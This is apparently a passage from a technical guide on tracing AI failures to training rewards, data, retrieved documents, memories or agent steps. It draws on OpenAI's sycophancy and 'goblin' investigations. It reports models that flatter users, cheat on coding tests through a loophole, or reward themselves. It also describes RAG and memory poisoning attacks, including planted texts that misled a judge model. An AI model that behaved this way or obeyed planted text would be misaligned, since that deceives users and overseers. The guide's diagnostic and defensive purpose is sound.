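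The example also shows how testing each change separately can miss the problem. By the formula used for the shop's refund promises, distinguishing a 2% rate from a 3% rate takes about 3,800 runs of each version, while distinguishing 2% from 12% takes only about 100. A small test of the combined update would have detected the rise if it had measured flattery.

### The cost of testing every combination

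Each combination of training changes needs its own trained model, and *n* changes make 2ⁿ combinations:

| Changes in the update | Models for removing one at a time | Models for all combinations | All combinations, trained five times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 7 | 32 | 160 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,024 | 5,120 |

The three changes that OpenAI names would make eight combinations, including the old model and the full update. The company says that it usually tests adjustments separately and then combines them, so it may already have had five of the eight: the old model, one model for each change and the full update. It would then have lacked only the three models that combine two of the changes. But the update contained other changes too, and each one doubles the number of combinations.

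A developer can train fewer models by grouping related changes. If it puts the reward changes in one group and the data changes in another, four models will show which group matters and whether the two interact. It can also estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. With ten changes, each order passes through nine intermediate versions, so 20 orders need at most 180 new models. That is still a lot of training, though far less than testing all 1,024 combinations.

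The last column allows for the randomness of training, which can be large. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, with two ways of asking it to score its own answers. Every run ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and one rewarded itself for announcing that it had written an excellent draft. Ordinary training should vary less, because letting a model choose its own reward probably magnifies small differences, and Zhong calls the work a toy project.

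### How OpenAI traced the goblins

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* shows that OpenAI had a list of suspected causes from the start of its flattery investigation, whereas the goblin investigation began with only a symptom. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

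This before-and-after comparison shows that something changed around the release, but it can't separate the effect of the new model from any change in what people asked it. OpenAI didn't find the figures alarming and didn't pursue them further until GPT-5.4, when its staff and users noticed a much larger rise.

The next clue came from sorting the mentions by personality, a ChatGPT option that adds a character description to the prompt. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This is still a correlation, because users chose the personality, and those who picked Nerdy may have talked more about fantasy games. But that would be hard to reconcile with such a large difference, and the Nerdy prompt did ask for playful language.

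OpenAI then looked for a cause in training by using its coding agent Codex to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the subject of the task as an explanation. But the answers with goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could have tested this without any training by replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" and scoring the answer again. It doesn't report such a test, or how much higher the answers with goblins scored.

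The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it couldn't directly explain goblins elsewhere. OpenAI therefore measured how often the words appeared at successive points in training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

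This is the closest the inquiry came to an experiment. OpenAI controlled whether the prompt was present, so users' choices can't explain the result. But it didn't vary the reward, so something else in the same training could have raised both rates. Only a second training run without the Nerdy reward would rule that out.

OpenAI also found a way the habit could grow. It reuses some of the responses that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them without any reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Finding these words in the data makes the explanation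 plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report how many there were, how many it would have expected anyway, or what happened when it trained without them.

Two later events fit this account. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Retiring it was an intervention on the prompt, and given the shares reported earlier, it should have removed about two-thirds of the mentions whatever had caused the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

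OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it couldn't be used to test these fixes. The best evidence would be the goblin rate of a later model, preferably one trained without the reward but on unfiltered data, since changing both at once would again make it unclear which change had the effect.

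### Small models that learned to say "goblin"

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks, run on much smaller models. The researchers prompted a model with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to mention goblins, then had it answer 10,000 ordinary questions. They kept the answers that mentioned goblins and used them to fine-tune models under various system prompts. They then measured how often each model mentioned goblins under the prompt it had trained with and under others.

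When they trained under the Nerdy sentence alone, the habit mostly stayed there. The rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. This seems to contradict OpenAI's explanation, but an earlier stage of training changed the result. The table gives averages over three special prompts:

| Training on goblin answers | Mentions under the special prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
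|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a special prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a special prompt therefore barely raised the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts by itself, but it added 21.6 points in a model that already mentioned goblins in general use. The two stages of training thus interact. If an untrained model never mentions goblins, the Shapley values for the rate under other prompts are 57 points for the first stage and 11 for the second.

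OpenAI's models could have gone through something similar. Once goblin-filled answers had entered the general fine-tuning data, the effects of later training on the Nerdy personality could have spread more easily beyond that personality. Reusing outputs may therefore matter more to the explanation than it first appears. OpenAI still traces the goblins in that data back to the reward, so this doesn't show that the reward was harmless.

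Zhao and colleagues think that habits spread when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default character. They trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 prompts and compared the models' internal activity under each prompt with their activity without a system prompt. The more the two differed before training, the less the behaviour spread. The average correlation was 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in the other.

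An intervention supports this. One model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing its answers under the default prompt cut that rate to 4.5%, without reducing how often it mentioned goblins under the training prompt.

These models learned by imitating answers that all contained goblins, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward that only tended to favour them. In a second experiment, the same team used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a loophole that let it write its own test. After training under a programmer's prompt, the model cheated in about 50% of its answers under that prompt and about 54% under a prompt that told it not to. So rewards given under one prompt can change behaviour under others, as OpenAI says, though a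 programmer's prompt may be closer to the default character than the Nerdy prompt is.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also supports transfer. In models fine-tuned to take on a persona, the rates inside and outside the training condition often rose together along a regular curve. OpenAI's two parallel rates are therefore consistent with transfer, but a shared outside cause could produce the same pattern.

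### When a habit appears during training

OpenAI's tracking of goblin mentions is a simple case of checkpoint comparison, which means running the same test on a series of saved checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) applies this method to sycophancy, using 741 checkpoints from 30 openly released models.

In their test, the model reads a short first-person story, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The score is the average difference

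$$S=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r,\text{opposing})-\text{flip}(r,\text{neutral})\big]$$

where *r* is the planted verdict and "flip" is the probability that the model abandons it. Subtracting the neutral case is essential. At one checkpoint, the model abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time when the user had applied no pressure at all.

Three models show how much the timing varies:

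| Model | When yielding appeared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | When data containing instructions entered the middle of training | Rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps |
| Apertus v1 8B | At supervised fine-tuning | Rose from 0.10 to 0.27 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Before the first available checkpoint | No lasting trend afterwards |

In most of the 30 models, the tendency was there before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy already had a measurable effect when taken from a checkpoint that had seen 210 billion of an eventual 15 trillion tokens. If GPT-4o developed similarly, the thumbs-up reward would have strengthened an existing tendency, as OpenAI's statement about holding sycophancy "in check" implies.

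Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model gives way on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant come from the same base model. On the peanut story, disagreement raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the chance for Meta's model only from 49% to 60%. The researchers also listed the fifth of questions on which another model gave way most. A list made from that model's preceding checkpoint was 90% correct, while one from a different model with the same base was only 50% correct. An average sycophancy score could therefore stay flat through an update while the model became much worse on particular questions.

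Like bisection, checkpoint comparison narrows down when a change happened. It doesn't identify the cause, because a new stage of training usually brings new data, a new objective and a different length of training at once. Huang and Cai say they locate changes "without isolating a causal ingredient". To isolate one, a developer would have to go back to the last good checkpoint and repeat the next stage with one ingredient left out, which takes much less compute than training from the beginning.

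### What changed inside the model

Model diffing compares the internals of two models instead of their answers. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's is of little use, but researchers can give both models the same text and compare their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. If the average difference points in the same direction for all kinds of text, that direction may reveal what the new training was about.

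*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this on models that were each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. An AI agent had to work out the purpose from the activation differences and could question the model a few times. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models, all but three. One model had learned a preference for cats from data that didn't openly mention them, and the agent identified this without questioning the model.

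The pass mark was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A more serious limit is that broad training, of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left few traces or none. The GPT-4o update was broad, so this method might well have found nothing in it. The method would easily work on a model trained only to mention goblins, but OpenAI's goblins came from one reward among many and may be harder to trace.

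A crosscoder, a more elaborate tool, learns a dictionary of patterns from the activations of both models together, with each pattern ideally matching one concept. Every pattern has one direction for the old model and one for the new. If the old model's direction has shrunk to zero, the concept seems to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that this direction can shrink to zero even though the old model uses the concept, because crosscoder training rewards using few patterns. An investigator could then wrongly conclude that an update had introduced flattery.

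Crosscoders also worked poorly on narrow fine-tuning until researchers adapted them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes the crosscoder concentrate on the differences between the two models. On ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it reliably found the directions behind the new behaviour. It beat other methods that learn a dictionary but only matched simpler methods that don't, so the extra complexity brought no clear gain in accuracy.

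A direction can look relevant and still have no effect, so researchers test it by steering, adding it to the activations and watching how the answers change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this test on pairs of models with different designs, such as Llama and Qwen. Steering can show that a direction causes flattery in the new model, but not whether the direction came from the thumbs-up reward or the fresher data.

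### Which training examples to blame

Training-data attribution looks for the examples that led to a given behaviour. The ideal method would remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see what changed, but nobody can do this with millions of examples. The Shapley value is even less practical because it considers every subset of the examples, and 1,000 examples have about 10^301 subsets. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches as requiring too much computation even for small models.

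Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Training on a text moves the weights in a direction called the gradient. If the gradient for a training example points the same way as the gradient for the answer under investigation, then learning the example made that answer more likely. The usual score is

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is the training example, *z*′ is the answer, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the model's parameters move in each direction. *H* is too big to compute for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

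In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that approximate retraining against real retraining. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training data and trained a second model on the rest. They then kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Each method's score is the share of its ten highest-ranked training sentences that were of the removed kind.

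| What the model had learned | Best influence method |
|---|---|
| Phrases like "there are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to a noun | 30% |
| Facts such as capital cities | At most 35% |

For "himself" and "herself", a plain search for shared words scored 100%. For facts, many of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Some apparent misses in grammar were indirectly relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" probably helps a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But the models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the results are too uneven for an investigator to trust a single list of suspect training examples.

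Sindlinger and colleagues also mention two theoretical problems. The effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of retraining, and scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group. If a thousand examples contain goblins, removing any one may change nothing, much as removing one of two redundant changes has no effect.

Goblins are also easy to trace because anyone with the data can search for the word. No single word identifies flattery, and an influence score based on one flattering answer tends to pick out training examples with similar wording. Kowal and colleagues therefore measure each example's influence on a direction inside the model that represents the trait. They fine-tuned models on data that was half harmful, such as bad medical advice, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. This substantially reduced the "evil" trait, and their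 method did best on all four datasets. A much simpler version only checks how strongly each example activates the direction. It often did about as well, and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

Results on realistic data are mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 7B that had started to comply with harmful requests after training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Removing the pairs that the method flagged and retraining significantly reduced the harmful compliance. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* ran a similar test on 25,000 fine-tuning examples, comparing the removal of top-scored examples with random removal, and found filtering much less effective than expected.

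One reason may be that deleting an example is a weak intervention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four models, deleting the top 2.5% of examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they kept the questions but rewrote the answers, behaviour changed in the intended direction, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. OpenAI might have more success rewriting its goblin metaphors than deleting them, though nobody has reported trying both.

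An investigator can also start from one particular answer and trace it back to training examples. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this by training the model briefly towards the answer and away from it, then checking which training examples become more or less likely. They report better results than earlier methods.

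There are so many attribution methods that a company could keep trying them until one pointed to the data it wanted to blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this risk. A company can guard against the suspicion by naming its method before it sees the results, and by retraining the model without the examples it blames.

Developers can also check training data for problems before they use it. Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted from the preference data alone how a model's values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between prediction and result, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. *Predictive data debugging*, from Goodfire, examined a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs and found that training on it improved general performance but made models less resistant to some harmful requests. Checking the thumbs-up data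 this way might have warned OpenAI about flattery, although the check would have had to cover all the update's changes together.

All these methods need access that outsiders rarely have. Ai2, which develops Olmo, notes that Goodfire relied on Ai2's published preference data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. OpenAI has not released the equivalents for GPT-4o or GPT-5.5, so outsiders can count mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers but can't check what caused them.

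## Finding the retrieved text or stored memory behind an answer

The online shop can test whether a document caused an answer by removing it from its own index and asking the same question again, which takes seconds. Outsiders can't do the same with a reward in OpenAI's training. It is harder for the shop to identify the right text and to still have a copy of it. Documents and memories change without a release, and memories differ between customers, so the text may be gone unless the shop saved it.

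### How text gets into the input

Looking up documents before answering is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called an encoder turns each passage in the index into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the encoder turns the question into an embedding too, and the harness picks the *K* passages most similar to it. A common measure of similarity is

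$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

where *q* and *d* are the embeddings of the question and the passage.

Because the system retrieves only the top *K* passages, a new document can change an answer by pushing out an old one. Suppose the shop retrieves three passages, and its return policy usually ranks third for questions about returning a bicycle. Someone adds a blog post about returning to cycling after an injury, and it ranks second for these questions. The policy drops to fourth, and the assistant has to guess the returns period, although nobody has changed the policy, the prompt or the model.

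Memory carries text between sessions. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) separates short-term memory, which a system typically discards after a task, from long-term memory, which persists. Long-term memory can hold specific experiences, general facts and skills, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026).

The stored text often differs from what the customer wrote. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026), for example, a model has to write the smallest standalone fact that keeps the useful detail. Rewriting can introduce errors. A customer might ask in March, "Don't I have 60 days to return things?", and the harness might save "Customer has 60 days to return purchases". *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, includes a rule against this kind of mistake. If a user asks whether a shoe is broken, the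 system must not record that it is. Without such a rule, the shop's assistant may promise this customer a refund in May while answering everyone else correctly.

### Removing passages at random

Context attribution means finding the parts of a model's input that led it to make a particular statement. A citation instead shows what supports the statement. If the model misreads a passage, that passage caused the answer even though nothing in the input supports it.

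Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that later studies often use for comparison:

1. Split the input into passages or sentences.
2. Remove some of them at random, keeping each with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to give the original answer from what remains.
4. Repeat this with other random selections, for example 32 times in all.
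5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the result from which passages were present.

The third step doesn't require generating a new answer. Multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the original answer's tokens yields the probability of the whole text, which avoids the hundreds of runs it can take to estimate a failure rate by counting. However, this measures only one exact wording, so the probability drops if the assistant would now promise the refund in other words, even though the failure remains. Scoring only the important phrase, such as "you can still return it", reduces this problem.

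The fitted formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_nv_n$$

where *p* is the probability of the original answer, *v*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* was present and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the passage's score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most of the scores to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few passages. This is why 32 random removals can be enough even for an input of 98 sentences. The attribution then costs about 32 times as much as the original answer.

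When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the input to change the model's answer, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

### Two copies of the same mistake

Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that they can return a bicycle after 40 days, and the input contained four passages:

- A: an old returns page that gives customers 60 days
- B: a copy of that page in the help centre
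- C: delivery charges
- D: opening hours

The probability of this answer is 90% if faulty passage A, faulty passage B or both are present, and 10% if neither is. Removing only one of them leaves the probability at 90%, so leaving out one passage at a time misses both. The same method misses two prompt lines when each is enough to cause a failure by itself.

Random removal sometimes takes out both copies together. On the formula's logarithmic scale, 90% is 2.2 and 10% is −2.2. Across all 16 combinations of passages, those with A average 2.2. Those without A average 0, because B is present in half of them. A therefore gets a score of 2.2, as does B, while C and D get 0. (This ignores LASSO's adjustment, which would shrink the scores slightly.)

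The scores identify the right passages, but the formula's predictions are poor:

| Copies present | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 96% |
| One | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% |

Going by the predictions, the shop would expect some improvement from deleting one copy, when in fact it has to delete both.

More copies make the problem worse. If ten passages repeat the mistake, a random selection leaves out all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so the chance that this happens in 32 selections is about 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method can fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few of the random removals to check the formula's predictions.

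An investigator could instead give the model one passage at a time. This finds every copy, but it misses passages that cause the answer only in combination.

### Tests with planted documents

Most experiments use documents that the researchers planted, so they know which ones the method should find. The search in *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) resembles a bisection that keeps several ranges open. The tool divides the input into groups, scores each group, halves the highest-scoring ones, and repeats until only single passages remain. It scores each group in three ways, by testing the group alone, by removing it from the input, and by computing a version of the Shapley value, then uses the highest of the three scores.

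One of their tests used questions from real Google searches and a database of 2.7 million texts. For each question, they planted five false texts, each of which could usually produce the wrong answer on its own. The system retrieved 50 texts per question, and each method had to name five suspects.

| Method | Planted texts found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one text at a time | 24% | 32.5 |
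| Asking the model to cite its sources | 74% | 0.9 |
| ContextCite, with 500 random removals | 83% | 179.5 |
| Giving the model one text at a time | 87% | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 144.2 |

Here TracLLM took 80 times as long as testing each text on its own and gained two percentage points. The extra time was worthwhile when two planted texts worked only in combination. In two such tests, TracLLM found 95% and 91% of the planted texts, while testing each text on its own found 14% and 36%.

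The researchers confirmed that the texts TracLLM flagged mattered by removing them. With three planted texts per question, the attack succeeded on 50% of questions before they removed the five flagged texts and 7% after, close to the 5% measured without any attack. But always flagging five texts guarantees false alarms when fewer than five are planted. With one planted text per question, only 18% of the flagged texts were planted, averaged over three sets of questions.

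A faster approach uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages the highest weights in each passage. It repeats this on random subsets of passages, because several texts with the same message split the model's attention. On questions that require more than one document, it found 95% of the planted texts in about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM found 80% in over 100 seconds.

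Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model the researchers use an open one as a stand-in, which may respond to different passages. Attention can also mislead when no stand-in is needed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a simple attention score came close to their method on one model but did badly on another. An investigator should therefore still remove the suspected passage and measure the failure rate.

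### Searching the whole database

When a faulty document is removed from the input, the retriever may replace it with another faulty one from the index. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which therefore repeats the retrieval. It retrieves five texts and uses a language model to check whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer. It removes those that do and retrieves again, until it has found five texts that the model classifies as harmless. In tests with three kinds of attack on three sets of questions, it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

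Many of the same researchers then built RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested on seven datasets and 15 attacks. It works down the ranking in groups of five texts, checking whether each group produces the wrong answer, and stops once half the groups tested do not. It then scores every text in those groups on three measures:

- how similar its embedding is to the question's
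- how well it helps a model predict the question
- how likely it makes the wrong answer

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the texts into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group of suspects. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. A search took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004.

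The same study shows that a method that scores well on known attacks can do badly on new ones. On two sets of questions, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts meant to make the assistant refuse to answer. The researchers attribute the misses to instructions in the planted texts that misled the model RAGForensics used as a judge. In their tests, ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of planted texts and wrongly flagged a similar share of harmless ones. RAGOrigin may have comparable weaknesses that its developers haven't found.

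They also tested RAGOrigin on a database that had changed before the investigation. After each wrong answer they added ten relevant texts for that question, and accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the planted texts were still in the database. If the shop has already corrected its returns page, searching the current index won't find the old version.

### Faulty documents that nobody planted

These results may not apply to the shop's outdated returns page. An attacker writes a planted text to match one question and force one answer, so it stands out on the measures RAGOrigin uses. An outdated page may score much like the harmless pages around it. RAGOrigin also splits the texts into two groups whether or not any of them is faulty, so it always flags something.

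The shop should therefore first check whether retrieval caused the error. Zhang and colleagues ask the model the same question without any documents and attribute the error to the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This check identified 97% of the wrong answers that had occurred without an attack, but it can still be wrong. If the model learned the 60-day period in training and also found it in a document, the check reveals only one of the two causes the shop has to deal with. If the model misread a correct passage, it can't repeat that mistake without the passage, so the check would wrongly point to the documents.

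In one well-known case, Google's AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a joking Reddit comment in the model's input, and report that TracLLM can pick out such comments. Advice this strange is much easier to match to its source than a wrong returns period that appears in 40 documents.

Attribution also can't identify missing passages, because it can only score those that were in the input. When the blog post about cycling pushed out the return policy, the problem was the missing policy. Claude Code's erased reasoning was a similar case. To find a missing passage, the shop has to compare the retrieved passages with those from when the assistant answered correctly.

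### Tracing an answer to a memory

There is little evidence on how well an answer can be traced to a stored memory. An investigator can treat memories as passages and apply the same methods. Wang and colleagues tried this on an agent that works with health records. The agent's input contained 50 stored experiences, three of which the researchers had planted. In tests of five attacks, TracLLM found at least 98% of the planted memories. Removing the five memories it named cut the attacks' success rates from 74–93% to at most 7%. However, the planted memories were designed to have a strong effect, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would find an honest mistake like the 60-day note.

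Memories written as standalone facts are easier to test than documents in one respect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that deleting a sentence from a document can change what a "he" in the next one refers to, whereas deleting a standalone memory doesn't change the meaning of the others.

After the shop finds the faulty memory, it still has to find out where the memory came from. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that memories come from sources of varying reliability, and that hostile text in memory can redirect an agent long after the agent first read it. An innocent error can last just as long. Suppose the assistant read the old returns page in March and saved "Returns period: 60 days" for several customers. The shop corrected the page in April, but in May the assistant still promises refunds to those customers. Searching the index doesn't reveal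 the error, because the index now holds the corrected page, and deleting one customer's memory leaves the others. If each memory linked to the conversation and documents it came from, the shop could find and delete every memory based on the old page.

### Swapping one component at a time

To separate memory and retrieval from the weights and the prompt, the shop can start with the setup that failed and restore one component at a time to its last good version. Suppose it has recently switched models, reworded its prompt and added a document promising to honour any longer returns period agreed with a customer. One customer has the memory "Customer has 60 days to return purchases". The shop runs that customer's conversation 100 times in each setup, with these invented results:

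| Component restored | Refund promises in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Previous weights | 38 |
| Previous prompt | 41 |
| Previous documents | 3 |
| Memory without the 60-day note | 2 |

Restoring either the documents or the memory removes almost the whole problem, so the harm comes mainly from the new document and the note together. This also explains why other customers see nothing wrong. To check this, the shop can start from the last good setup and add the document and the note, first separately and then together. If the promises return only with both, the new weights and prompt weren't needed to cause them.

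By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, about 15 runs of each setup would be enough to distinguish 40% from 3%. Checking whether the new weights account for the difference between 40% and 38% would take more than 9,000 runs of each.

A swap can easily change more than one thing. If the model writes its own search queries, a new model may retrieve different passages, so the shop should give the saved passages directly to both models. It can then repeat the test with live search to see whether the new queries matter. The harness may also save new notes to memory during a run, so the shop has to restore the same copy of the memory before every run to keep the first run from affecting the second.

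If restoring the old passages solves the problem, the shop still has to find out why the search results changed. Someone may have edited a document, a new document may have displaced the right one, or a new encoder may have ranked the same documents differently. To tell whether the encoder or the documents caused the change, the shop can run the old encoder on the current documents and the new encoder on the old ones. It has to recompute the embeddings each time, because embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable.

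To test a stored memory, the shop can also copy the suspected note into an otherwise empty test account. If the refund promises appear there too, the rest of the customer's history isn't needed to explain them.

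## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

Swapping components shows which part of a system a failure depends on, but it treats each run as a single pass or fail. An agent's run can have dozens of steps, each a message or an action, and the mistake that makes it fail may come long before anything looks wrong. Researchers call the search for that mistake failure attribution. The task is to identify, from the log of a failed run, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success and the agent that took it.

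### The visible error and the decisive one

Suppose the online shop divides its work among four agents, each with its own prompt. A customer asks to return a bicycle that arrived 40 days ago, ten days past the limit.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks the order agent when the customer's purchase arrived |
| 2 | Order agent | Finds two orders, a bicycle and a helmet, and opens the newer one, which is the helmet |
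| 3 | Order agent | Reports a delivery 12 days ago |
| 4 | Policy agent | Finds the 30-day limit |
| 5 | Coordinator | Concludes that the customer is in time |
| 6 | Reply agent | Promises a refund for the bicycle |
| 7 | Coordinator | Tries to pay the refund and gets an error, because the order contains no bicycle |

The only error message comes at step 7, but the trouble started at step 2. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define the decisive step by an experiment. Keep everything before step *t*, replace the action at *t* with a correct one, and let the system run on from there. The answer is the earliest step for which this works:

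$$t^*=\min\{t : Z(\tilde\tau_t)=1\}$$

Here τ̃ₜ is the run with step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The order agent could also have mentioned the helmet at step 3, and the coordinator could have asked about it at step 5. Either would have prevented the false promise, which is why the definition specifies the earliest step. Step 1 is harder to judge. The order agent would not have had to guess if the coordinator had said "bicycle", but people can reasonably disagree about whether a vague request is an error.

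Studies usually report two scores: the share of logs in which a method identifies the right step, and the share in which it identifies the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure and that one score can rise without the other. In this example, someone who blames step 3 has the right agent but the wrong step.

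### Judges that only read the log

Much of this research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 logs of failed runs. Some logs come from hand-built agent systems and the rest from algorithm-generated ones. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several annotators reviewed each log independently and settled their differences by discussion. The annotators initially disagreed on about 20% of the logs and were unsure of 15% to 30%.

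The benchmark includes three ways of asking a model to find the mistake. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and answers in one call. In the step-by-step method, it goes through the log in order and decides at each step whether the mistake has happened. In binary search, it repeatedly chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, as in bisection, but nothing is run, so each choice is only the model's judgment from reading the text.

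The step accuracies published with the benchmark were 25.5% on one of its two parts and 8.8% on the other. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three methods with newer models and compared them with later ones. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
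| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| ErrorProbe, the best earlier method here on steps | 59.8% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A model that reads the whole log at once gets close to the mistake but rarely finds the exact step. DeFA first works out which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces each suspicious event back to its source and forward to its effects. In the shop's log, it would ideally link the false promise at step 6 to the wrong order at step 2. When the researchers withheld these links from the final judgement, step accuracy fell to 40.2%. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of the longest logs (33 to 130 steps).

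Other groups train a model for the task. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Jin and colleagues train a small network on a model's internal activity as the model reads the log. Their method beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the benchmark's two parts.

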